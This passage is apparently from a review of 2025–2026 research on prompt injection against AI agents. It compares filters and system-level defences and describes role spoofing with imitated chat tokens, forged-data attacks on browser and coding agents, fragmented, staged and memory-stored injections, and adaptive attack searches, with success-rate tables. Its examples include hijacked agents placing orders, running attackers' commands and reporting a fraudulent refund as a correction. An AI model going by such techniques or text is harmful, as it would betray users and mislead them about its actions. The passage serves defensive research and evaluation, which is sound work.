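Tests with real attacks also show that a strict filter can interfere with an agent's ordinary tasks. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared filters on 180 AgentDojo cases, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of cases with no defence and in 20.5% with Prompt Guard 2, which did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PIGuard, another filter, cut the rate to 1.1%, but the agent then completed only 58% as many ordinary tasks as before. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, ran these comparisons to evaluate his own rival defence.

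That defence, CounterSteer, alters the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) instead of classifying text, so that the model is less likely to treat text in tool results as instructions. The wording of the attack still matters. Russinovich tried up to 24 wordings on each test case and counted the attack as successful if any wording worked. Attempts to make the agent call the attacker's tool succeeded in 3 of 18 cases, while attempts to change a value in a call the agent was already going to make succeeded in 13 of 18. The most effective wordings were bland corrections, whereas he had fitted the defence to injections that claimed authority. The gap between the two attack types is large, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few cases.

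*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports the same kind of weakness in another defence that works on activations. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the defence became less effective as injections were more heavily obfuscated. Refitting it on obfuscated examples restored some of its effectiveness, but attacks at the stronger levels of disguise still succeeded 22–34% of the time.

### Getting past the model

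Some attacks imitate the format that the program uses to mark who wrote each message. The program starts each message with a special token, which ordinary text cannot produce, followed by a word such as "user" or "tool". If an attacker types something that looks like the special token, the program converts it into several ordinary tokens. A model could therefore tell real messages from fake ones by attending only to the real special tokens, but experiments show that models often don't do this.

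Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, gave agents the same malicious instructions in plain text and in imitated chat format. Across six open models, the imitated format raised the average ASR from 5.2% to 32.1% on three of AgentDojo's settings, and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. On InjecAgent, the ASR rose from zero to 57.3% against GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's own format marks roles only weakly, so imitating it gives the injection little authority. Imitating a different model's format also worked, and worked better the more closely that format resembled the target's.

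Chang and colleagues also placed the malicious instruction inside an invented conversation in which the user and the assistant gradually agree to carry it out. Written as plain text, this disguise reduced the ASR on InjecAgent from 50.1% to 16.6% against Llama 4 and from 16.5% to 1.6% against Grok-2. On AgentDojo, however, it raised the ASR against Qwen3 from 17.5% to 60.9%. Someone who tested on only one of these benchmarks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about invented conversations in general.

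Newer models are still vulnerable to fake user messages. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) took the attacker goals from AgentDojo's office workspace and sent each one in two ways, as a real request from the user and as a fake user message inside a tool result. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the real requests and 47.8% of the fake ones. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% and 29.7%, respectively. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 5, at 65.5% and 43.2%.

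An injection can fail because the model recognises that the text didn't come from the user, or because the model would refuse the request whoever sent it. Comparing fake requests with real ones separates these two cases. Claude Opus 5 refused or failed at most of the requests, but about equally often for real and fake ones, so its low injection success rate is no evidence that it could tell them apart. In a second test with ordinary, harmless tasks, the fake messages succeeded over 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

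These rates may overstate the danger to a finished product. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, whereas a real tool may remove or alter some of them. Their main results also don't include a comparison with the same requests written as plain injections, so they can't show how much the imitation raises the rates.

Edelman and colleagues tested which cues the models were using by asking them who had sent a piece of text. In some trials the wording pointed to the wrong sender, and in others the formatting did. GPT-5.4 erred more often when the wording was misleading, while Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever erred on those trials but failed on fake formatting. The researchers then trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B separately against each kind of disguise. Training against misleading wording did not protect it from imitations of its own chat format, and training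 against fake formatting did not protect it from misleading wording. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same kind of disguise will therefore get a good score that may not extend to the other kind.

Edelman and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. A small classifier reads the model's activations and estimates which sender the model attributes each piece of text to. The program compares this estimate with the true sender and can raise an alarm when they differ. The detector separated clean inputs from attacks almost perfectly on held-out tests, although the researchers had trained it on conversations made of random tokens. It can only catch injections that impersonate someone, so it would miss a false fact on an invoice.

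Less evidence exists about gradual changes of topic. *TopicAttack* (2025) tested them by planting instructions in documents that a chatbot retrieved to answer 900 questions. Against Qwen2-7B with no defence, plain instructions succeeded 70.7% of the time and the gradual version 99.2%. An abrupt attack that only pretended the first request was finished reached 96.8%, so most of the gain probably did not come from the gradual change.

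The gradual version made a much larger difference against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction. On Qwen2-7B, each of the five abrupt attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, while the gradual one succeeded 92% of the time. On Llama 3 8B with the same defence, the gradual attack succeeded 0.4% of the time. The attack also included an invented conversation and a reminder to ignore later instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the change of topic. These are small models from 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

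It isn't clear whether stronger models are more or less vulnerable to disguised injections. Stronger models can decode more of them, and with the Python tool, GPT-5.2 obeyed 20.6% of Graves's invisible instructions, averaged over all levels of help, compared with 1.6% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed more often than the larger Claude Opus 4 (71.2% compared with 51.1%), so decoding ability is not the only factor.

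Some models also resist the hidden instruction after decoding it. When Graves rewrote the instruction as an explicit order to ignore everything else, Opus 4's rate fell from 32.0% to 23.9% and GPT-5.2's from 11.8% to 6.1%. The models had full decoding rules in all of the trials with the explicit order but only in some of the others, so worse decoding probably doesn't explain the fall. Sonnet 4's rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, which the extra decoding help could explain. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 carried out more of the fake requests than its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (29.7% against 22.0%), but fewer of the real ones.

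### False facts in trusted fields

In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft described attacks they call agent data injection (ADI) in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In an ADI attack, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on facts that the attacker has forged, so the attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction that overrides the user's request.

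When an agent fetches an email, the tool returns a record with several fields, using punctuation to show where each begins and ends. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent has good reason to trust, and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one email and the start of another from the user's colleague. The mail tool still treats the whole text as one body, but the model may read it as two emails and trust the forged address on the second. In the Amazon refund case, by contrast, the buyer's false claim stays in his own evidence file, and the agent gives it more weight than it deserves.

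SQL injection also relies on misplaced punctuation, but the attacker has to match the database's syntax exactly. Programmers can prevent it by escaping the user's punctuation, which marks it as ordinary text. A language model doesn't read punctuation by strict rules, so an imperfect imitation can still work. Choi and colleagues found that escaped punctuation worked about as well as several other imitations, with success rates of 36–43% for GPT-5.2 on JSON, a common format for structured data.

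The researchers demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- **A wrong click.** Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser give the model a summary of the web page in which every button has a number. A planted product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to read more reviews and placed an order.
- **A false author.** The user asks Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Gemini CLI to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger's comment contained a second, fake comment under a maintainer's name, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the user's computer.
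- **A check that never happened.** The user asks one of the same three coding agents to review a proposed code change and accept it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change included a forged record of the agent having already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent accepted the real, malicious code without reading it.

Most of these products ask the user before acting, but that gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't name the button. The coding agents explained their reasoning, which looked sensible because it rested on the forged facts. The click attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't predict. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on the products, but not how often.

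Choi and colleagues ran 157 cases on six models, asking simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about data with forged entries. The models returned the attacker's answer in 31–43% of attacks on JSON data and in 33–100% of attacks on web pages. Forgeries that formed a complete record worked much better than those with stray fields, which succeeded in only 12–20% of JSON cases. On web pages, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 93% against the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but they succeeded every time against both GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini.

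The researchers then added 108 false-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them and 935 of AgentDojo's existing instruction attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false-data attacks 49.1%. The table gives the success rate of the false-data attacks under each defence.

| Defence | What it does | ASR, false data |
|---|---|---|
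| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for attacks | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from carrying out the plan | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the planning model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
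| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments by rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The Prompt Guard 2 filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 false-data attacks. It looks for text that tries to give the model instructions, and a forged sender or button number contains no instructions. Because the filter missed about two-thirds of the instruction attacks, their very low success rate was mostly due to GPT-5.2's own resistance, and that rate alone would overstate how well the filter works.

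AlignmentCheck checks whether the agent's actions fit what the user wanted. In these attacks they do, because the user wanted the maintainer's fix and the agent treats the attack as that fix. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one referral. IsolateGPT has a similar weakness because the attacker changes the data the plan uses without needing to change the plan.

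CaMeL's basic design is also vulnerable, because the quarantined model that reads the email can pick out a forged address, which the program then passes to the next step. The version with normal tracking should have caught more of these cases, but a bug made it lose track of untrusted data. Choi and colleagues found the bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

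Random field names were a less disruptive compromise. The agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, and the attacker could no longer convincingly forge a particular field. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a history it had to total. Progent, which barely helped in the Amazon tests, more than halved the attack success rate here because some of its rules covered the values that the attacker had changed.

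The results show that an agent can resist nearly all of AgentDojo's instruction attacks and still be seriously vulnerable to forged data. The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% does not mean that forging data is generally hundreds of times more effective than giving instructions. The two sets of attacks had different goals, and some forged-data attacks succeeded if the agent merely gave a wrong answer. AgentDojo's instruction attacks have also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them.

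An attacker also needs to know how the agent formats its data. If the software runs on the user's computer, the attacker can inspect the program or its traffic. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to find, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team had got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal theirs. The outlet knew of no use of the attack outside research. Choi said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but none had told the team of a released or planned fix.

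## Experiments on injections delivered in several steps

Most of the attacks described so far put the whole attack in one piece of text. An attacker can also spread an attack over several pieces of text, actions or sessions. Researchers call all of these multi-step attacks, but the three kinds exploit different weaknesses, and a low attack success rate doesn't mean the same thing for each.

The agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague on Slack could face any of four:

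- **Fragments.** The attacker splits one instruction between two emails, and the attack works only if the agent puts the pieces together.
- **Staged actions.** An email contains a false claim that the agent copies into its notes and later relies on when it chooses a recipient. Each action advances the attack while the agent carries on with the summary.
- **Late exposure.** The third email contains an ordinary, complete injection, which the agent reads only after it has done other work.
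- **Stored content.** The agent saves text from an email to its long-term memory and acts on it in a later session.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as staged only if at least two causally linked steps each advance the attacker's goal while the agent continues the user's task. Splitting an instruction into pieces is not enough, since the agent may read all the pieces and then carry out the attack in a single action.

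### Why more steps can help an attacker

Splitting an attack into several steps can make it more likely to succeed, even though each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose an explicit request to forward the user's mail works 5% of the time. The attacker replaces it with three innocuous-looking steps, each of which works 60% of the time once the previous one has worked. All three succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of attempts, more than four times as often as the explicit request.

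This advantage shrinks with each added step. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, a five-step chain succeeds 7.8% of the time and a six-step chain 4.7%, slightly less than the explicit request. A defender also needs to stop only one step. In the three-step chain, cutting the success rate of any one step from 60% to 6% lowers the overall rate to 2.2%.

The calculation assumes that agents accept innocuous-looking steps more readily than explicit requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Who Pays the Price?* using StakeBench, a benchmark set in a working copy of an online shop. They planted text to make agents buy a product that the attacker preferred. An agent called BrowserUse bought the product in 70.8% of runs when it was in the category the user was shopping for, and in 30.6% when it was in a different one. For another agent, NanoBrowser, the rates were 79.2%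 and 27.8%. These attacks had one step, so the results support the assumption about single steps but don't test a chain of them.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one-step and multi-step attacks. The one-step attack was AgentDojo's note, written to look like a message from the user. The multi-step attack broke the attacker's goal into separate tool calls and planted text over up to five turns to make each call look like part of the user's task. The attack success rate was higher for the multi-step attack against GPT-5.1 (21.5%, up from 2.1%) and GPT-4o (79.9%, up from 62.5%). It barely changed against Gemini 3 Flash (43.1%, up from 41.0%), and neither attack ever worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

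Besides having more steps, the multi-step attack used a language model to rewrite its text in response to what the agent did, while the one-step note was fixed. Such rewriting requires an attacker who can keep changing what the agent reads during the task, which someone who sends a single email cannot do.

Jiang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that defences designed for one-step attacks don't reliably stop longer ones. A classifier that scanned tool results cut the success rate of multi-step attacks from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o and from 21.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5.1. Repeating the user's request, which had helped against AgentDojo's fixed note, cut the rate on GPT-5.1 only from 21.5% to 20.8%.

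### Instructions in fragments

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious instruction into two incomplete pieces and added a cue for the agent to combine them. They put the pieces and the cue into long, otherwise harmless text that the agent would read during its task. An automated search then revised the wording based on the agent's responses.

Seven models were tested on email, GitHub and Slack tasks. Each setting had three user tasks, and each task was paired with nine attacker goals, such as leaking data, damaging someone's reputation or deleting something, for a total of 81 task-goal pairs per model.

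The researchers ran four versions of the attack on four of the models to see which part of it mattered. Each version had the same search budget. The table gives the average ASR.

| | No filler text | 8,000 tokens of filler text |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0% | 75.3% |

Fragmented instructions worked only when surrounded by long filler text, which did not make full instructions more effective. It isn't obvious why the fragments failed in all 324 pairs without filler, since two neighbouring fragments and a cue to combine them are close to a full instruction, and full instructions worked in 29.3% of pairs.

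Lee and colleagues chose these four models because fragments had helped most on them. Across all seven models, fragments with 8,000 tokens of filler reached 61.4%, compared with 32.8% for full instructions without filler. On GPT-4.1 the two were almost equal, at 58.0% and 56.8%. On the small model Ministral-3-14B, a different search method using full instructions reached 84.0%, compared with 63.0% for the best result with fragments.

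A pair counts as a success for the attacker if the search finds any version that works, and each search could run the agent up to 129 times. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, 129 runs would produce at least one success 93% of the time. The reported rates therefore apply to an attacker who can test many versions on a copy of the agent, and a single planted text might work much less often. The comparison between fragments and full instructions is still fair because both had the same limit on runs.

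Fixed fragments in long text succeeded in only 5.1% of pairs without search, compared with 61.4% with search. The search clearly matters, but some of the gap may come from having more attempts rather than from better wording.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed both pieces by replacing one or both with neutral text in attacks that had worked. The attacks never worked when only the cue remained. With one piece left in place, they worked in 0% to 29.3% of trials, depending on the model and setting, so some pieces must have revealed more of the instruction than intended.

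In another test, the two pieces arrived in separate tool results, so a filter that checked each result separately would never process the whole instruction. The average ASR was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000, compared with 61.4% when both pieces were in one place. The researchers also repeated the pieces and added more text encouraging the agent to combine them, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of separating them. With 16,000 tokens, the ASR was 96.3% for Ministral-3-14B but 3.7% for Qwen-3.6-27B, down from 72.8% when both pieces were in one place.

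GPT-5.6-Luna was by far the most resistant model. Fragments in one place succeeded against it in 8.6% to 14.8% of pairs, depending on the amount of filler, and fragments in separate tool results never succeeded. Full instructions reached a success rate of at most 2.5% with any of the search methods, so a test that used only full instructions would have made the model look safer than it was. The success rates don't show whether the model failed to combine the fragments or combined them and then refused.

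### Staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex

In the staged attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, the agent accepts a false claim and acts on it several steps later, without having to assemble an instruction. In one case, a shop's agent compares refunds with orders, payments and returns. In a normal run, it issues two refunds and notes that the shop has already refunded a third order.

In the attacked run, the response to the first refund also contained a false statement that the payment processor had returned the earlier refund on the third order. The agent checked that the order, amount and payee matched the shop's real records, but it didn't check whether the earlier refund had been returned. It then paid the $3,612.59 refund a second time and listed the payment in its report as the correction of an error.

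Liu and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on eight kinds of work, including code review, email and system administration. The agents worked in isolated workspaces with simulated tools. For each agent, they first recorded 320 runs with no attack. Other language models then read the record of a run and designed an attack to fit that task. The agent repeated the task with the attacker's text in place. If the attack failed, an analysis of the failure guided the next design.

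After human review, the researchers kept 240 successful attacks on Claude Code and 239 on Codex, each matched with the normal run it was based on. Of these 479 attacks, 87% needed at least three steps. In 81%, the agent still completed the user's task in full, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the attack.

These 479 pairs show that staged attacks can work on both products across many kinds of task, but they give no success rate because the researchers kept only attacks that worked. In the earlier counts, the researchers found a successful attack for 505 of the 837 combinations of task, goal and injection point they tried on Claude Code (60%), and for 765 of the 1,016 they tried on Codex (75%). These percentages aren't attack success rates either, and they don't show that Codex is easier to attack, because the two agents faced different mixes of goals,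 different numbers of attempts and attacks designed by different models.

The attacker in these tests is also unusually well informed, because it has a complete record of the agent doing the same task. Some of the attacks used tool descriptions or skills (packaged instructions that a user installs for the agent), which someone who can only send an email cannot change. Still, the search found at least one successful attack for all 320 tasks on each agent, so an attacker who can study a routine task in advance has a good chance of finding one that works.

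### Deciding which action to block

Staged attacks are difficult to stop because most of what the agent does in an attacked run is legitimate. A filter that screens the false refund notice runs too early to check what the agent does with it, and a review at the end comes after the agent has sent the money. Liu and colleagues therefore tested auditors, programs that check each message or tool call with outside effects just before it happens and either allow or block it.

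They labelled 3,112 such actions from the attacked and normal runs, and an auditor should block 1,140 of them. A simple rule that blocks any action that depends on text an attacker could have written would also have blocked 84–100% of the legitimate actions, because agents routinely rely on files and tool results.

Their own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), uses a language model to trace where each part of an action, such as the amount or the recipient, came from and what led the agent to choose it. In the refund case, copying an amount from a tool's response is ordinary, but treating a claim in that response as authority for another payment is not. PAA blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written changed it in a way the user's task doesn't justify, and that text either steers the decision without authority or contradicts other evidence.

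With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditing model, PAA blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack on both Claude Code and Codex. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of the other actions on Claude Code and 7.7% on Codex. With GPT-5.5 as the auditing model, it blocked 88.9% of the attack actions on Claude Code and 67.9% on Codex, but wrongly blocked 21.9% and 14.0% of the other actions, respectively.

The strongest rival to PAA using Claude Sonnet 5 was an auditor called ARGUS. It caught 44.1% of attack actions on Claude Code and 47.3% on Codex, and wrongly blocked 32.5% and 15.8% of other actions. ARGUS caught fewer attacks than PAA partly because it does not judge an agent's final message, and the researchers counted these unjudged messages as allowed. On tool calls alone, ARGUS caught 75.4% and 77.8% of attack actions, compared with about 87% for PAA, and still wrongly blocked many more actions.

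False blocks add up over a run. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA would have interrupted 5–7% of the normal runs that included an outside action or a lasting change, and withheld the finished result in 8–14% of all normal runs. With GPT-5.5, it would have interrupted 11–16% and withheld the result in 21–38%.

Liu and colleagues ran the auditors on recorded runs, so they don't know what the agents would have done after a block. They also didn't test attacks aimed at the auditors, which read the attacker's text. They acknowledge that the auditors can miss false data if nothing else in the record contradicts it.

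### Injections that the agent reaches late

An injection placed late in a task may fail because the agent never reads it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted the same injections in the result of one tool in a sequence, varying that tool's position from first to fifth. He ran 20 scenarios at each position with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and inferred from the number of tool calls in each run whether the agent had reached the injection. The last column shows the number of successes divided by the number of runs that reached it.

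| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it | Successful attacks | ASR, all 20 runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st tool | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2nd tool | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3rd tool | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4th tool | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5th tool | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Over all runs, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by two-thirds between the first and second positions. The agent had usually answered the user before calling the second tool, so most runs never reached an injection placed there. Among runs that did reach the injection, the ASR fell only from 67% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance with so few runs. The ASRs of zero at the last positions are even weaker evidence of resistance, because every task needed at most three tools and the agent rarely called a fourth.

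Rashidi points out that 12 of the 18 successful attacks came from the first tool result and suggests that cleaning only that result would stop 67% of them. This holds only if attackers spread their injections evenly over the five positions and don't react to the defence. An attacker who knew that the program cleaned only the first result would put the injection in the second. Many real tasks also take far more than three calls, so the agent would be more likely to reach that injection.

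He repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded at any position. With the injection in the first tool's result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs and so never saw it. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and did not follow the injection. The score of 0% therefore reflects both resistance to the injection and a tendency not to use tools, and only the resistance would help a user who needs the agent to look things up.

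Wang and colleagues measured the same effect by changing where the agent started. When BrowserUse began at the shop's home page and had to find the product itself, the attack induced a purchase in 70.8% of runs, compared with 97.2% when the agent started at the planted text. If agents were equally susceptible in both cases, about 73% of the runs from the home page must have reached the text (0.708 ÷ 0.972). The researchers' inspection of the runs suggests that the agents were failing earlier in the task, but starting at the text also gives the agent a shorter history, which may also have affected the rate.

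A more capable agent gets lost less often, so it will read more of the injections in its path. If it is no better at resisting them, its measured attack success rate (ASR) will rise. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of StakeBench runs overall, depending on the agent and model. Those rates may understate the risk to an agent that is better at shopping but no better at resisting injections. The tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and newer models may also be better at resisting.

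### Instructions stored in memory

Many assistants now save information from one session for use in later ones, so an injection can take effect long after the assistant reads it. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The assistant reads one malicious email, and some of its content ends up in memory. The user then has up to 100 ordinary sessions before mentioning something sensitive, such as their health or taxes. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal information in that message to the attacker.

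Storing the text also hides where it came from. In the first session, the program labels the email as a tool result, which models have some training to distrust. In later sessions, it adds the stored text to the system message, which models normally trust more. Defences that look for instructions in tool results will therefore miss the stored text.

The researchers used an automated search to write the attacks, then tested them on cases they had not used in the search. The attacker knew how the memory system worked but could not write to it directly. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after 100 ordinary sessions, with no added defence.

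| Memory system | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The agent saves facts to a list that it sees in every session | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | A second model extracts facts, and a search retrieves relevant ones | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable history | A search retrieves relevant pieces of old conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history | The agent sees as much of the old conversations as will fit | 100% | 60% |

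GPT-5-mini was much safer with the explicit list than with the other memory systems, so a result for a model with one kind of memory is weak evidence about the same model with another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack did not steadily weaken as more sessions passed. Results varied a great deal with the order of the ordinary sessions. When the researchers shuffled these sessions 20 times for the recent-history system, the attack worked every time in 14 shuffles and much less often in the other six.

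The attack succeeds only if the program stores the text, brings it back in the sensitive session, and lets the agent send the email. Das and colleagues tested four defences that each target one of these three steps. The next table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable history. Utility is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Step it targets | ASR | Utility |
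|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% | 99% |
| Store only what the user wrote | Storing | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after the agent reads outside content | Storing | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | Retrieving | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending after the agent reads untrusted content or memories | Sending | 0% | 71% |

Storing only the user's own words looks like the best compromise on average, but the agent can no longer reliably remember its own earlier suggestions, and its success on tasks that need them fell from 95% to 25%. Blocking outgoing email stopped the attack with every model and memory system tested, but the agent could no longer read an email and reply to it without the user's help. With the 80-character limit, the ASR for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the explicit list stayed at 85%, because the search found attacks short enough to fit.

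An agent that resists injections within one session may still be vulnerable to attacks through its memory. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every multi-step attack that tried to add a task during a session, but attacks through memory succeeded 38.8% of the time. The memory attacks planted false records of the user's preferences, which made a later harmful action look like something the user had already approved. The two sets of attacks had different goals, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of memory alone.

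A memory defence can also score well because the agent never tries to send anything, which leaves the last step untested. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a later defence evaluated on the same benchmark, runs the whole agent but also tests that step directly. The test program takes an address from the poisoned memory and tries to pass it to the email tool, so the result doesn't depend entirely on whether the agent tries to send an email.

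## Tests in which the attack adapts to the defence

A defence that blocks the fixed note AgentDojo injects may still fail against an attacker who can revise the note and try again. Adaptive tests measure this by letting the attacker base revisions on how the defended agent responds.

The case for testing this way comes largely from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defences that stopped the known attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that broke such defences. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many of them failed against attacks adapted to them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, all of which had already been through adaptive tests. An adaptive test can therefore still miss an attack that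 works, especially if the testers don't want to find one.

### Propose, run, score, revise

Most adaptive tests repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes an injection, runs the agent on it, scores the result and revises the injection. In an invented example, ten user tasks require the agent to read the same bill, and the attacker wants a payment to an outside account. The first injection works in none of the ten tasks and the second in two. A revision of the second works in five. The search stops at a set limit on trials, and the researchers report the best injection it found.

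The main methods differ in how they revise the injection. In black-box search, a language model rewrites the injection after seeing how the target behaved. Gradient methods use the target model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to estimate which changes to the text would make the response the attacker wants more likely. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model over thousands of attempts, rewarding it when it succeeds. The trained model can then write new injections without further search.

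The table gives one or two examples of each method. The numbers of trials for TAP, GCG and PISmith are calculated from the settings the researchers report.

| Method | Kind | What the attacker needs | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo | Black-box search | A count of successful attacks | 6 new injections per search, each tried on several user tasks |
| TAP | Black-box search | The agent's replies and tool calls | Up to about 100 injections per search |
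| GCG | Gradient method | The model's weights | About 205,000 variants per search |
| PISmith | Trained attacker | Repeated access to a target during training | About 45,000 injections in training |

An attacker who uses gradients can try all these variants on a private copy of the model, while a black-box attacker has to either build a realistic copy of the agent or send each trial to the real one, where the developer might notice.

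### Ten defences against a search of six rounds

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo in June 2026 and have since revised it. It keeps the tasks and scoring of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but adds a search for new injections. The attacker knows what general kinds of defence exist but not which one the agent uses or what the user will ask. The attacker learns only how many injections succeed, which a real attacker could find out by counting the payments that arrive.

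Each search covers one attacker goal and one place where the attacker can write, and starts from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's note. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the five best injections so far, guesses what kind of defence is blocking the others and writes a new one. The program scores the new injection on the user tasks that involve reading text from that place. After six rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring new injection. A single injection has to work for many requests, so the attacker's task is harder than in *Divide and Inject*, which ran a separate search for each pair of tasks.

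The main tests used five models and 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because agents had completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five models. The utility figures are for 57 user tasks without an attack.

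| Defence | Family | Utility | ASR, fixed note | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder before each tool result | Prompt-level | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
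| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed note, but AutoDojo's injections succeeded against it in 28.0% of cases. In one successful attack, the user asked a banking agent to pay a bill saved as a file. PIGuard scores each sentence and removes those that look like injections. It removed most of the fixed note, but left AutoDojo's version untouched because it looked like part of the bill, with a small fee and new payment details. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that it had settled the bill.

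The 28.0% figure comes from a small model released in 2024. On the other four models, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard ranged from 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Haiku with no defence, so the low rate for Haiku isn't evidence that PIGuard works. In a separate test with the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard again stopped every copy of the fixed note, but AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard cut that agent's utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

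Testing a defence only against a fixed attack can overstate how well it works. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injected instructions, cut the fixed note's success rate from 22.6% to 2.3%. Against AutoDojo, it cut the success rate only from 16.5% to 14.7%.

The system-level defences resisted attack better. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from untrusted content, and CaMeL also checks where arguments came from. Rewording an injection doesn't change its origin, so these defences should resist reworded injections as long as their policies are correct. DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance but relies on a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and that judgement can depend on wording. AutoDojo's ASR against DRIFT was more than double the fixed note's on all five models, although it never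 exceeded 9.0%.

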